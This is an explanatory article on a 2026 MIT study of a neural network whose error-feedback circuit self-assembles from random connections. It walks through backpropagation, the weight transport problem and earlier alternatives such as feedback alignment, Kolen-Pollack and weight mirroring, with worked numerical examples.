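# How a Neural Network Can Assemble Its Own Learning Circuit: The 2026 MIT Study

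## What did the MIT researchers report, and what problem were they trying to solve?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units and the connections between them. It learns as a training procedure adjusts the strengths of those connections. Engineers normally design the whole procedure, including the route that carries information about a mistake back to the connections responsible for it. On October 9, 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, 2026) in *PNAS*, describing a network in which this route also forms during training. They gave the connections random strengths at the start and let simple rules change them. The network developed a forward pathway that sorts images into categories and a feedback pathway that carries corrections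 to the forward one.

The researchers themselves chose the number of layers, the division into two pathways, the rules for changing connections and the point where errors enter. They proved that when the two pathways line up closely enough, the forward connections change almost as they would under gradient descent, the standard method of machine learning. They also found that, on seven standard image collections, the network was about as accurate as one trained in the standard way.

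Qianli Liao (a postdoctoral fellow), Liu Ziyin (a research scientist) and Yulu Gan (a graduate student) contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Brian Cheung, Mark Harnett and Tomaso Poggio. Liao belongs to Harnett's and Poggio's laboratories at MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research, and the work is mainly aimed at understanding brains. In MIT's announcement of the paper, *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*, Michalowski (2026) quotes Liao on how a brain differs from an engineered network: "The brain doesn't have an external designer or architect." A network that works well because someone designed it to may therefore reveal little about how animals learn.

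The McGovern Institute says the group's main goal is to better understand the brain. Liao adds that this understanding could eventually improve machine learning too, but he acknowledges that a self-organizing network does not necessarily learn as the brain does. Poggio hopes that brains and machines share a mechanism at a fundamental level, which would be true if the brain uses these circuits.

Under the paper's learning rules, a connection into a neuron changes according to signals that *other* connections deliver to the same neuron. The announcement illustrates these rules with a slogan from neuroscience, that neurons which fire together wire together. This simplification could mislead readers, and the authors write that their rules are "not strictly Hebb", referring to Donald Hebb, the psychologist behind the slogan.

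Liao, Ziyin and colleagues first described the circuit in a December 2024 preprint, *Self-Assembly of a Biologically Plausible Learning Circuit*, and recast it in a manuscript of February 25, 2026, *A Cortical Motif for Learning with Vectorized Errors*. The *PNAS* article followed in October with a reworked proof and, for one image collection, very different accuracy figures. The technical details below come from the *PNAS* article. The circuit was named "SAL" in the preprint but is called the Self-Assembling Motif (SAM) in the published article, where Self-Assembling Learning (SAL) refers to the general problem of how a learning system can form out of local interactions.

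### How a network learns from its errors

Each unit in a network holds one number, its activity. To compute it, the unit multiplies the activity of each unit in the layer below by the strength of the connection between them, called a weight, and adds up the products. It then applies a fixed function to the sum. The forward pathway of the MIT network uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a very common function that leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without this bend at zero, any stack of layers would be mathematically equivalent to a single layer, and the network could draw only straight boundaries between categories.

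CIFAR-10, one of the seven image collections, holds 60,000 color photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and dogs. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three color values per pixel, so the input layer needs 3,072 units. The output layer has ten units, one per class. In one set of runs, Liao and colleagues put three hidden layers of 200 units each between the input and output layers, which gave the forward pathway almost 700,000 weights.

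During training, the network classifies a photograph, and an error function converts the gap between its output and the correct answer into a single number, larger for worse answers. Gradient descent reduces this number in small steps. Each step requires knowing, for every weight, how fast the error would rise or fall if only that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. The training program then changes each weight in the direction that lowers the error, in proportion to its rate, and a constant called the learning rate scales the change. Programs usually estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples (256 images in the MIT experiments), a method called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

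Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each connection contributed to an error. A crude solution is to increase a single weight by a tiny amount, run the network again, record the change in error, restore the weight, and repeat for every other weight. For the network just described, that would take almost 700,000 runs to make one step. Anyone trying to explain learning in the cortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain, faces the same problem. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020) write in *Backpropagation and the brain* that the effect of a cortical synapse on behavior is hard to determine because the synapse, a junction through which neurons pass signals to one another, sits deep inside a multilayered network.

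### Backpropagation in a chain of three units

Backpropagation is the standard solution. It computes the whole gradient in one forward pass and one backward pass, however many weights the network has. A network with one unit in each layer is enough to show how this works.

Suppose the input unit has activity 1. It connects to a hidden unit with weight 0.5, and the hidden unit connects to the output unit with weight 0.4. The hidden unit's activity is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the output is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. ReLU doesn't change these values because they are positive. If the correct answer, called the target, is 1, the error at the output is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The error is positive, so the output should rise.

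The second weight is easy to adjust because it leads directly to the unit whose error is known. If the error function is half the square of the gap, the rule from calculus is that a weight should change in proportion to the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end. Here that product is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the second weight grows by 0.04, from 0.4 to 0.44.

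The first weight leads to the hidden unit, which has no target of its own, so the unit's error has to be calculated from the output's error. The hidden unit affects the output only through the second weight, 0.4, so raising its activity by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. Its share of the output's error of 0.8 is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. By the same rule as before, the first weight changes by the error at the receiving end, 0.32, times the activity at the sending end, 1, times the learning rate, 0.1. It therefore grows from 0.5 to 0.532.

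Running the chain forward again gives 0.532 × 0.44, or about 0.234. The error has shrunk from 0.8 to about 0.766, and many repetitions would bring it close to zero.

In a real network a hidden unit feeds many units above it, and its error is the sum of all their errors, each multiplied by the weight of the connection that leads there. If the hidden unit also fed a second output unit through a weight of −0.3, and that unit had an error of 0.1, the hidden unit's error would be 0.4 × 0.8 + (−0.3) × 0.1 = 0.29. In matrix notation, with W for the table of weights between two layers and δ for the list of errors in a layer,

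δ(lower) = Wᵀ δ(upper),

where Wᵀ, the transpose of W, is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. Where ReLU had silenced a unit on the way forward, the program sets that unit's error to zero. Then it repeats the operation one layer further down, until it reaches the input.

Hebbian learning, the rule described by the slogan about firing together, is simpler than backpropagation but does not use the target. It changes a weight in proportion to the activities at its two ends. In the chain, the first weight would grow in proportion to 1 × 0.5 even if the target were 0 and the output needed to fall. *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026) contrasts this with backpropagation, which coordinates the changes across all the neurons of a network to reduce an error at a distant point. Hebbian learning instead picks up statistical regularities in which neurons are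 active together. That is useful, but it gives a connection early in the chain no information about whether the final answer was right.

### The weight transport problem

The step 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 is a problem for a theory of the brain. The number 0.4 is the strength of a connection that carries signals forward, from the hidden unit to the output unit, but backpropagation uses it in a calculation that runs backward. This is easy on a computer, because the program can read the weight from memory. Typical chemical synapses, however, pass signals in only one direction. An error signal from the output neuron to the hidden neuron would have to return along other fibers, through synapses with strengths of their own, and the calculation would be correct only if the return connection had a strength of exactly 0.4.

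EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure for brain science, explains in *Using noise to regulate information flow in neural networks* (2026) that brains rely on local interactions, and that one synapse has no known way to "read off" the exact strength of a distant one. EBRAINS adds that engineers meet the same obstacle when they build neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons and synapses directly in hardware to save energy. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.

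Even if the forward and return connections happened to match at birth, they would have to stay matched as the network learned. In the example, the first learning step changes the forward weight from 0.4 to 0.44, so the return weight would have to change to 0.44 too. The same would be true after every later step and for every connection in the network.

A mismatched return connection can slow learning or push it in the wrong direction. If the return connection had a strength of 0.1, the hidden unit would receive 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 instead of 0.32, and the first weight would move in the right direction at a quarter of the correct speed. If the strength were −0.4, the hidden unit would receive −0.32, and the first weight would shrink, pulling the output away from its target. So in a chain, only the sign of the return connection has to be right. Mismatches matter more in wide layers, where each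 hidden unit receives a blend of many errors and wrong return weights give a wrong blend. Still, an inexact copy of the forward weights might be enough, and much of the research on biologically plausible learning has explored how inexact it can be.

### Addresses, phases and signs

Weight transport has had the most attention, but neuroscientists have other reasons to doubt that the brain runs backpropagation. One is that backpropagation must deliver a separate number to each hidden unit. The 0.32 in the example belongs to one particular unit, and a layer of 200 units has 200 such numbers, generally all different. If a brain used a separate feedback pathway, each forward neuron would seem to need a partner in that pathway wired only to it. Liao and colleagues consider this neuron-by-neuron matching as serious a difficulty as weight transport. They point out that several well-known alternatives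 to backpropagation relax the requirement for equal weights but still rely on the designer to wire in the matching by hand.

It was long unclear whether brains send individual neurons their own teaching signals or broadcast one value, roughly "better" or "worse than expected", to many neurons at once. In February 2026, the MIT Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported that a team under Harnett had found evidence of individualized teaching signals in mice, published that month in *Nature*. The finding weakens the objection that such signals do not exist, but it does not explain how they come to reach the right cells.

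Timing is a separate difficulty. In the example, the change to the second weight was the error (0.8) multiplied by the hidden unit's activity during the forward run (0.5). The error is only available after the forward run ends, so the activity value has to be kept until then. A program can store it, but an animal's eyes keep delivering new images in the meantime, which change the activity of its neurons.

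Like backpropagation, the MIT circuit runs its forward pathway first and its feedback pathway afterward. Liao and colleagues say that this ordering makes the mathematics tractable and is not a complete model of a brain in real time. They suggest that each synapse could keep a brief record of its own recent activity, called an eligibility trace, until the feedback signal arrives, so the brain would not have to store a copy of the whole forward run. They leave a continuous-time version of the circuit to future work.

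Errors can also be negative, which is hard for neurons to signal. The error in the example was positive, but if the output had been 1.8, it would have been −0.8, and the weights would have had to shrink. Neurons communicate mainly by firing, and a firing rate cannot drop below zero. Most neurons also either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, so a single cell cannot easily send "more" on one occasion and "less" on the next. Neurons could perhaps signal errors as departures above and below a steady background rate, or use separate cells for the two signs, but a theory would have to explain the added machinery. The MIT circuit does not solve this problem. In the accuracy tests, Liao and colleagues applied no ReLU to the feedback units, so those units could take negative values.

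The circuit therefore addresses two of the four objections, the ones about copied weights and matched neurons. Those are arguably the two that concern wiring, which the authors set out to explain.

### Could the brain come close without copying?

In the 2024 preprint, Liao and colleagues described a consensus among neuroscientists that the brain is unlikely to use backpropagation, and added that no alternative yet had experimental support. But backpropagation is only one procedure for obtaining a gradient, and the brain might still obtain something close to the gradient by other means. In 2020, Lillicrap and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, argued that it may well do so.

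They began from the fact that feedback connections are everywhere in the cortex. It is hard to see how these connections could deliver the strict kind of error signal that backpropagation requires, but they could raise or lower the activity of the neurons they reach, and the size of the change could stand in for the error. Suppose the hidden unit from the example has an activity of 0.5 on the forward pass, and feedback from above then raises it to 0.53. The difference, 0.03, is positive, so the synapses onto that neuron strengthen. If the feedback had lowered the activity to 0.47, the difference would have been −0.03. Feedback can therefore carry a negative error even though no neuron has a negative activity, and each synapse needs only information from the cell it touches. However, synapses must compare the neuron's activity at two moments, so some form of the timing problem remains. The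 feedback must also push each neuron in roughly the right direction, which again raises the question of how the return connections acquired suitable strengths.

*New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation, Offers Insights for Understanding Learning* (Yuan, 2020) also quotes an evolutionary argument from Lillicrap and colleagues. Because following a gradient works very well in deep artificial networks, they thought it likely that the slow evolution of the thousands of genes controlling the brain would favor getting as close as possible to the gradients needed to train its trillions of synapses. This is a reason to look for gradient-like learning in the cortex, but it does not identify a mechanism. The advantage of such learning is also weak evidence that it exists, since there must also be a path by which it could evolve.

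A further problem is that thousands of genes cannot specify trillions of synapses one by one. If the cortex contains circuits that carry error signals to precise targets, the genome can encode at most a rough plan for them, and the details must come from somewhere else.

Liao and colleagues argue that most proposals for brain-like learning start with a circuit that can already assign credit. The feedback pathway is in place, each of its neurons is paired with the right partner, and the theory explains how the forward weights improve from then on. Such a theory assumes the structure whose origin most needs explaining, a gap the researchers call "architectural circularity". They set out to get the credit-assignment circuit itself to form from random connections, with each connection responding only to signals available at its own location.

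Their circuit still needs a short starting plan. It must have two pathways, one running up through the layers and one running down, and the connections between them may influence learning without directly driving activity. The researchers think biological development could plausibly supply such low-information instructions. The rules set the strengths of all four sets of connections, which run within each pathway and in both directions between the two.

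## How did earlier methods send errors back without copying the forward weights?

Several earlier methods use the same two-pathway layout as the MIT circuit. The forward pathway has weights W, and the feedback pathway has weights of its own, written W̄. Where backpropagation uses Wᵀ to pass errors down, these methods use W̄:

δ(lower) = W̄ δ(upper).

Each forward weight then changes by the same rule as in backpropagation. The methods differ in where the values of W̄ come from and in how closely W̄ must resemble Wᵀ.

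### Equal changes and slow forgetting

In an early proposal, Zipser and Rumelhart gave every forward connection a separate return connection and applied the same change to both. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and the network computes exactly what backpropagation would. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* objects that this brings back the implausible symmetry, because the forward and return weights end up identical. The proposal also doesn't explain how the weights came to be equal at the start.

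Kolen and Pollack (1994), in *Backpropagation without weight transport*, removed the need for an equal start by adding weight decay, a small loss of strength at every step. For one forward connection W and its return connection W̄, the rule is

ΔW = A − λW
ΔW̄ = A − λW̄,

where A is the change that learning calls for and λ is the fraction lost per step. Subtracting one line from the other cancels A. The gap between the two weights therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − λ at every step, whatever the network is learning, and after t steps (1 − λ)ᵗ of it remains.

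In the chain from the previous section, the forward weight from the hidden unit to the output unit was 0.4, and the first learning step added 0.04. If the return weight starts at 0.1 and both weights decay by 1% per step, the forward weight becomes 0.4 + 0.04 − 0.004 = 0.436, and the return weight becomes 0.1 + 0.04 − 0.001 = 0.139. The gap between them shrinks from 0.3 to 0.297. It falls to about 0.11 after 100 steps and about 0.002 after 500. Without decay, it would stay at 0.3.

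Decay also wears away what the forward weights have learned. A gentler decay of 0.01% per step would do less damage, but the gap would take 10,000 steps to fall to 37% of its original size. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), which revived the method, gave no proof that a good balance between decay and learning rate always exists.

Akrout and colleagues also saw a biological problem in the original version. Kolen and Pollack's diagram shows a weight change being calculated in one place and then sent to two separate synapses, which is no easier for a brain than moving the weights themselves. Akrout and colleagues instead had each synapse calculate the change for itself. In the chain, the forward synapse receives the hidden unit's activity, 0.5, as its input, and the feedback pathway delivers the error, 0.8, to its neuron. The return synapse receives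 the error as its input, and the forward pathway delivers the activity to its neuron. Both synapses multiply the same two numbers, so they calculate the same change.

The two synapses must also learn and decay at matching rates. Kunin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry*, wrote that requiring exactly matching updates is as biologically suspect as requiring exact weight symmetry, though they found that the method could still train good models with some noise in the updates. von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, doubt that real neurons could keep the updates symmetric, because neurons are so noisy and vary so much in shape.

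The effect depends on the kind of mismatch. If every return synapse learned at half the forward rate, with the same decay, W̄ would settle at half of Wᵀ. Hidden units would then receive errors of half the proper size, but in the right proportions. Rates that varied between synapses would distort the proportions, although each return weight would still tend toward the same sign as its forward counterpart.

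### Copying only the signs

Keeping just the signs turns out to be enough for a good deal of learning. Liao, Leibo and Poggio (2015), in *How Important Is Weight Symmetry in Backpropagation?*, two of whom are also authors of the 2026 study, trained networks in which each return weight has the sign of its forward counterpart and an unrelated size. In the simplest version every return weight is +1 or −1:

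W̄ = sign(Wᵀ).

In the previous section's example, a hidden unit feeds two output units through weights of 0.4 and −0.3. When the output errors are 0.8 and 0.1, backpropagation assigns the hidden unit an error of 0.29. Sign symmetry replaces each weight with 1 or −1, according to its sign, and gives 1 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.7, which is too large but has the right sign. If the output errors are 0.8 and 0.9, the correct value is 0.32 − 0.27 = 0.05, but sign symmetry gives −0.1, which has the wrong sign.

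Such mistakes are in the minority over a wide layer. The errors reaching a layer can be treated as an arrow with one coordinate per unit, and a method can be judged by the angle between its arrow and the one backpropagation would deliver. At 0° the two agree, and at 90° they are unrelated. If the forward weights follow a bell curve centered on zero, the cosine of the angle that sign symmetry adds at each layer is the average size of a weight divided by its root-mean-square size, which is about 0.8, or 37°. The cosines multiply from layer to layer, so after three layers the angle is about 60°. The signal still points in a direction that reduces the network's error, but less directly with each layer it passes through.

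The sizes of the return weights do cause another problem. Forward weights in a wide layer are usually much smaller than 1, so replacing them with +1 and −1 on the return path makes the errors grow at every layer until they are too large to use. Liao, Leibo and Poggio tested 15 datasets and found that they had to stabilize the network. One method was batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity over a batch of examples to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Another was a method they named Batch Manhattan, which keeps only the sign of each weight's gradient.

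On CIFAR-10, plain sign symmetry had an error rate of 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. With both remedies, the rate fell to 19.3%. The fairer comparison is with gradient descent using the same two remedies, which reached 17.9%. Ordinary gradient descent had an error rate of 22.7%. Learning got steadily worse as the experimenters gave more of the return weights the wrong sign.

Sign symmetry reduces the information that must pass between the pathways but does not eliminate it. When a forward weight changes sign during training, its return weight must change sign too. *Frozen Backpropagation* (2025) describes this as replacing weight transport with "sign transport", which has to continue throughout training. In *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2018) suggested how brain development might set up the matching signs,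 but this would not by itself handle later sign changes.

### Random return weights

Feedback alignment avoids copying the forward weights. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, gave W̄ random values and never changed them. At first, the errors sent back through W̄ are useless, at an angle of about 90° to the correct ones. The angle shrinks during training because the forward weights change until the fixed return weights deliver useful errors.

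The chain shows how this can happen. The previous section said that a return weight of −0.4 would make the first forward weight shrink and pull the output away from its target. That is correct for the first few steps, but the effect changes if training continues. Suppose the units have no ReLU, so the hidden unit's activity can go negative. The forward weights start at 0.5 and 0.4, the target is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1.

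The first weight falls at every step and drops below zero on the 15th, making the hidden unit's activity negative. The second weight changes by the error times that activity, so it starts to fall as well and becomes negative on the 33rd step. The output is the product of the two weights, so it is now positive, and from here on both weight changes reduce the error. By step 60 the output is about 0.98, and the weights are settling near −1.15 and −0.87. The return weight is still −0.4, and the forward weight it was supposed to match now has the same sign. However, the error rose from 0.8 to about 1.23 before it came down.

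With many units per layer, the same effect appears in the algebra. Let W₀ hold the weights from the input x to the hidden layer, W the weights from the hidden layer to the output, and e the list of output errors. The hidden activity is h = W₀x, and the two sets of weights change by

ΔW₀ ∝ W̄ e xᵀ
ΔW ∝ e hᵀ.

The first rule adds W̄e to the hidden activity that the input x evokes. The second rule multiplies that activity by e, so W gains a term proportional to e eᵀ W̄ᵀ. If the errors of different output units are about equally large and unrelated, e eᵀ averages to a positive multiple of the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). W then drifts toward W̄ᵀ without any synapse comparing the two sets of weights.

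Lillicrap and colleagues showed the sequence by training in three phases. They adjusted W₀ with W frozen, then W with W₀ frozen, then W₀ again. Learning in the hidden layer became effective only in the last phase, after information about W̄ had passed through W₀ into W.

They also stated how good the match has to be. Learning goes in a useful direction as long as, on average,

eᵀ W W̄ e > 0,

which means that the errors W̄ delivers lie within 90° of the correct ones. Fast learning needs a smaller angle than that. On handwritten digits the method made 2.1% errors, against 2.4% for backpropagation, even though the angle never reached zero. It still managed 2.4% after the experimenters had removed half of the forward and return connections at random.

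Feedback alignment works poorly in deeper networks. In the two image-recognition networks that Akrout and colleagues trained, with 18 and 50 layers, the angle stayed above 80° in most layers, and feedback alignment failed almost completely on a large photograph collection. The cosine of 80° is 0.17, so in those layers at most about a sixth of each step goes in the direction of the gradient. In the small linear example, W̄ᵀ can shape W through a single intermediate set of weights, but in a deep network every layer has to adapt to the random weights above it while the layers above are also changing.

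### Learning the return weights from noise

Akrout and colleagues' other method, the weight mirror, adapts W̄ to the forward weights without changing them. It works because a layer's response to random input reveals the layer's weights.

A return synapse can learn a forward weight without access to it by averaging the product of the hidden unit's activity and the output. Suppose two hidden units, a and b, feed one output unit through weights of 0.4 and −0.3, and each hidden unit fires at random with an activity of +1 or −1. The output is 0.1 when both are +1, 0.7 when only a is, −0.7 when only b is, and −0.1 when neither is. Multiplying a's activity by the output gives 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, which average 0.4, the weight from a. For b, the products are 0.1, −0.7, −0.7 and 0.1, which average −0.3, the weight from b.

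For whole layers, with noise x and response y = Wx, the rule is

ΔW̄ = η x yᵀ − λW̄.

If the noise has a mean of zero and the units fire independently with variance σ², then x yᵀ averages σ²Wᵀ. Decay removes the random starting values, and W̄ settles at a positive multiple of Wᵀ. The units have to fire independently because if a and b always fired together, both averages would be 0.1, and their return synapses would settle at the same weight.

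This requirement complicates the procedure because noise that is independent in one layer produces correlated activity in the next, so neighboring layers have to take turns. The network also needs a "mirror mode" in which the forward neurons fire noisily and drive the feedback neurons to copy them. Akrout and colleagues suggest that mirroring could happen during sleep, before birth or in short breaks from a task. In their experiments, the networks spent the first two passes through the training data entirely in mirror mode, then mirrored briefly after each batch.

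In the 50-layer network, it kept the angle between W̄ and Wᵀ below 12° in every layer and the angle between the delivered and correct errors below 25°. The Kolen-Pollack network did better, with both angles near zero within 20 passes through the data.

Guerguiev, Kording and Richards (2019), in *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment*, found another way to get the same information, using the fact that a neuron either fires or doesn't. The rest of the network is in nearly the same state whether a neuron's input just reaches the firing threshold or just misses it, so a difference in the next neuron's response must come from the impulse itself. Comparing the two cases gives an estimate of the forward weight, which the network can use to train the return weight.

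### One partner for every unit

These methods explain how return weights could become suitable, or why they need not be, but they explain much less about the connections between the two pathways. A forward synapse needs the error for its own neuron, and in the Kolen-Pollack and mirror methods a return synapse needs the activity of one particular forward neuron. The MIT group writes V for the connections from the forward pathway to the feedback pathway and V̄ for those in the other direction.

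Liao and colleagues compare their circuit with gradient descent, feedback alignment and weight mirroring in a table of which connections exist and which can change. The table marks V and V̄ as missing for all the earlier methods. The text of the 2024 preprint describes them more exactly, as present but fixed at the identity matrix, and groups the Kolen-Pollack method with weight mirroring. Each feedback unit then connects to a single forward unit with a strength of exactly 1. In a layer of 200 units, that means 200 connections of the right strength and none at the other 39,800 possible places. Sign symmetry is not in the table, but it rests on the same assumption, since Liao, Leibo and Poggio described a separate "error network" with the same layout as the main one.

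Accurate return weights don't help if the feedback units send their signals to the wrong hidden units. Suppose hidden units a and b feed an output unit through weights of 0.4 and −0.3, and the output unit has an error of 0.8. The correct errors for a and b are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and −0.3 × 0.8 = −0.24. Now suppose the feedback unit that receives a's activity sends its signal to b, and the one that receives b's activity sends its signal to a. The return weights can still learn 0.4 and −0.3 perfectly, but a gets −0.24 and b gets 0.32, so both move in the wrong direction.

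Crossing the wires harms feedback alignment less than the group's table suggests, because the return weights are random anyway and crossing them only exchanges one random set for another. A variant, direct feedback alignment, sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through fixed random connections, so it has no chain of feedback units that would need partners. Feedback alignment therefore uses the pairing only by convention, but the two methods that perform well in deep networks require it.

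Liao and colleagues argue that a developing brain would need an elaborate genetic program to wire each ascending chain of neurons to exactly one descending chain. It would not matter which cells were paired, because the labels on the units are arbitrary, but the pairs would have to be exclusive and reciprocal. Each forward cell's fiber must reach one feedback cell and avoid all the others of the same type, no other forward cell may connect to that feedback cell, and the feedback cell's own fiber must connect back to the same forward cell. Both populations also have to be the same size.

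Akrout and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2019 and pointed to precise wiring elsewhere in nature. The nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* is wired very consistently, as are the compound eyes of insects. In the cerebellum of at least some mammals, each Purkinje cell, a large output neuron, connects with exactly one climbing fiber, the type of input often thought to carry error signals. The cerebellum is the most relevant example because it shows that a mammal can build many exclusive connections. It does not show that the cortex builds them, or that each fiber could return an error to the same cell whose activity it receives.

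Neurons don't need separate partners if the same ones carry activity upward and errors downward, but a theory must then explain how the two signals share a cell without interfering. Akrout and colleagues also suggested that something looser than strict pairing might be enough, and that the network might learn it. The MIT study pursues that idea. The 2024 preprint adds that competition among synapses, in which the strongest suppresses the others, could turn random connections into one-to-one connections, though it is not known whether the cortex does this.

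### Newer work on return weights

Recent models have removed the mirror's separate mode. *A Variational Latent Equilibrium for Learning in Neuronal Circuits* (Brandt et al., 2026) uses phaseless alignment learning, a 2024 technique that relies on the noise neurons produce during normal operation, so alignment can continue while the network works and learns. A little of each neuron's noise passes through the forward weights and affects the layer above. The return synapse correlates the neuron's noise with the activity coming back from that layer, and a decay term clears out old values, much as in the mirror.

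In *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?*, Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio (2025) removed the alternation between forward and feedback runs by modeling activity and weights with continuous-time equations, in which forward and error-carrying weights change at the same time. Learning then depends on how long an input and its error are present together. If both last T seconds and the error arrives Δ seconds early or late, the useful part of the weight change is proportional to T − |Δ|, and is zero once |Δ| exceeds T. An image shown for 0.2 seconds with an error 0.05 seconds late would produce 75% of the full effect. In simulations on shrunken images of digits, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of chance, when the delay reached the duration of the image. Networks that pass errors down layer by layer tolerated less delay, because each extra layer adds lag.

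Neither advance explains how the forward and feedback pathways become paired, but two other lines of work allow a looser pairing. In *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines*, Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio (2025) treat feedback alignment, the Kolen-Pollack method and the MIT circuit as cases of one rule, in which a synapse changes according to two signals that reach its neuron at different times. Their theory allows a feedback pathway of almost any shape. To test whether learning depended on exact wiring, they simulated 100 circuits, each with a random 70% of the possible connections between neighboring layers. The weight changes came to line up with the gradient.

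The other example, from outside the MIT group, is a 2026 model by Max and colleagues, which von Hünerbein and colleagues describe. Separate populations of neurons carry predictions and errors. The populations can differ in size, and a loose match between them is enough for learning. So the MIT circuit's rivals no longer all assume strict pairing, though the comparison table might suggest they do. Max and colleagues' model still needs an additional mechanism, such as learning from noise, to align its return weights with the forward ones. The MIT circuit has no separate mechanism for this and changes its return weights by the same type of rule as the connections between the pathways.

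## How is the network wired, and what rules change its connections?

The MIT circuit has a forward stream and a feedback stream, called upstream and downstream in the papers. They run side by side, with one feedback layer beside each hidden layer of the forward stream. At the top, an error module compares the answer with the target and passes the difference to the feedback stream.

The network has four sets of weights. W runs up the forward stream, and W̄ runs down the feedback stream. V runs from the forward stream to the feedback stream, and V̄ runs in the opposite direction, both between layers at the same height. Liao and colleagues swap the directions of V and V̄ in one sentence of the appendix to their February 2026 manuscript, but their equations match this description.

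Each set of weights connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the other. With 200 units per layer, V has 40,000 weights at each hidden layer, all starting at random values. The only fixed connections in the MIT circuit are those into and out of the error module. They run one to one, so each output unit's error returns to that unit, and the circuit has to learn the routing only in the hidden layers.

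*The Self-Assembling Brain* (Huh, 2026), a commentary on the *PNAS* article, divides the four sets of connections by their effect on the receiving unit. The driving connections, W and W̄, set the unit's activity. The modulatory connections, V and V̄, deliver learning signals without changing its activity.

### One training cycle

A cycle begins with the forward pass. Each forward layer computes its activity from the layer below:

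h(upper) = ReLU(W h(lower)),

where h is the list of activities in a layer. The output layer skips the ReLU, so its values can be negative. The cross-connections, V and V̄, play no part in this pass, and the network's answer is the same as it would be without a feedback stream.

For each output unit, the error module then calculates one number that gives the direction and distance the output should move. If the error function is half the squared gap, as in the chain of three units, this number is the target minus the output. Suppose a photograph shows a cat, and the network's outputs are 0.3 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog". The targets are 1 and 0, so the errors are 0.7 and −0.6.

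These errors become the activity of the top feedback layer. The feedback pass carries them down:

h̄(lower) = W̄ h̄(upper),

where h̄ is the list of activities in a feedback layer. This has the same form as the feedback pass in the earlier methods, but h̄ no longer has to hold one error per forward unit. It is a set of signals from which V̄ will assemble the errors.

The feedback pass is linear, with no nonlinearity such as ReLU. Backpropagation sets a hidden unit's error to zero if the unit was silent on the forward pass. The MIT circuit cannot do this in the feedback stream because no feedback unit corresponds to a particular forward unit. Huh calls skipping this step a "straight-through approximation".

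A linear feedback pass can compute the wrong error even when the return weights are perfect. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two units in the next hidden layer through weights of 0.4 and −0.3, and the errors there are 0.8 and 0.1. If both upper units were active, the lower unit's error is 0.32 − 0.03 = 0.29. If the first upper unit was inactive, the lower unit could not have affected the output through it, so the correct error is −0.03, but the linear pass still gives 0.29. Huh notes that this shortcut works well on standard image collections, but that it is unknown how much it reduces performance on more strongly nonlinear tasks.

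After the feedback pass, the cross-connections V̄ and V deliver teaching signals. V̄ combines the activities of a feedback layer into one signal for each forward unit, and V combines the activities of a forward layer into one signal for each feedback unit. All four sets of weights then change, and the next cycle starts.

### The four rules

The basic building block, or motif, covers two neighboring layers. It contains the W and W̄ that run between them, the V at the lower layer and the V̄ at the upper layer. Liao and colleagues give the full rules in the manuscript's appendix. With h standing for the activity after ReLU and the feedback stream kept linear, they are:

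ΔW = η_W G V̄ h̄(upper) h(lower)ᵀ − γW

ΔW̄ = η_W̄ V h(lower) h̄(upper)ᵀ − γW̄

ΔV = η_V h̄(lower) h(lower)ᵀ − γV

ΔV̄ = η_V̄ h(upper) h̄(upper)ᵀ − γV̄

Δ means the change in one step. Each η is a learning rate, which can differ across the four sets. In the experiments, V̄ needed the highest rate, usually four times that of W. The constant γ sets the weight decay, which keeps unused connections weak. G is a table that acts as a gate. Its diagonal has a 1 for every upper forward unit that was active and a 0 for every silent one, so the weights into a silent unit change only by decay.

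A column of numbers times a row of numbers, such as h̄(lower) h(lower)ᵀ, gives a table with one entry for every pair of units. The first rule, for one connection from unit j to unit i, therefore comes down to

change = learning rate × teaching signal at i × activity of j − decay,

as long as unit i was active. Backpropagation has the same rule with the true error in place of the teaching signal.

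Under all four rules, a synapse changes by its own input times the sum that the other kind of synapse delivers to the same neuron. A forward neuron receives one sum through W, which sets its activity, and another through V̄, which is its teaching signal. Each W synapse therefore changes by its own input times the V̄ sum, and each V̄ synapse by its own input times the W sum. W̄ and V are related in the same way at a feedback neuron. The rules are local because each synapse uses only signals that reach its own neuron.

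Ziyin and colleagues treat this pairing of signals as the smallest unit of a learning circuit. It requires only that a neuron receive two signals at different times. Both could even come from one axon, the fiber that carries a neuron's output, firing twice.

The rules contain several older methods as special cases. They reduce to the Kolen-Pollack method when each forward unit has one feedback partner, V and V̄ are fixed at the identity matrix, and each feedback unit is silenced when its partner is silent. The rule for W then becomes h̄(upper) h(lower)ᵀ, and the rule for W̄ becomes h(lower) h̄(upper)ᵀ, which is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. With the same setup, freezing W̄ at random values gives feedback alignment, and keeping W̄ equal to Wᵀ gives backpropagation.

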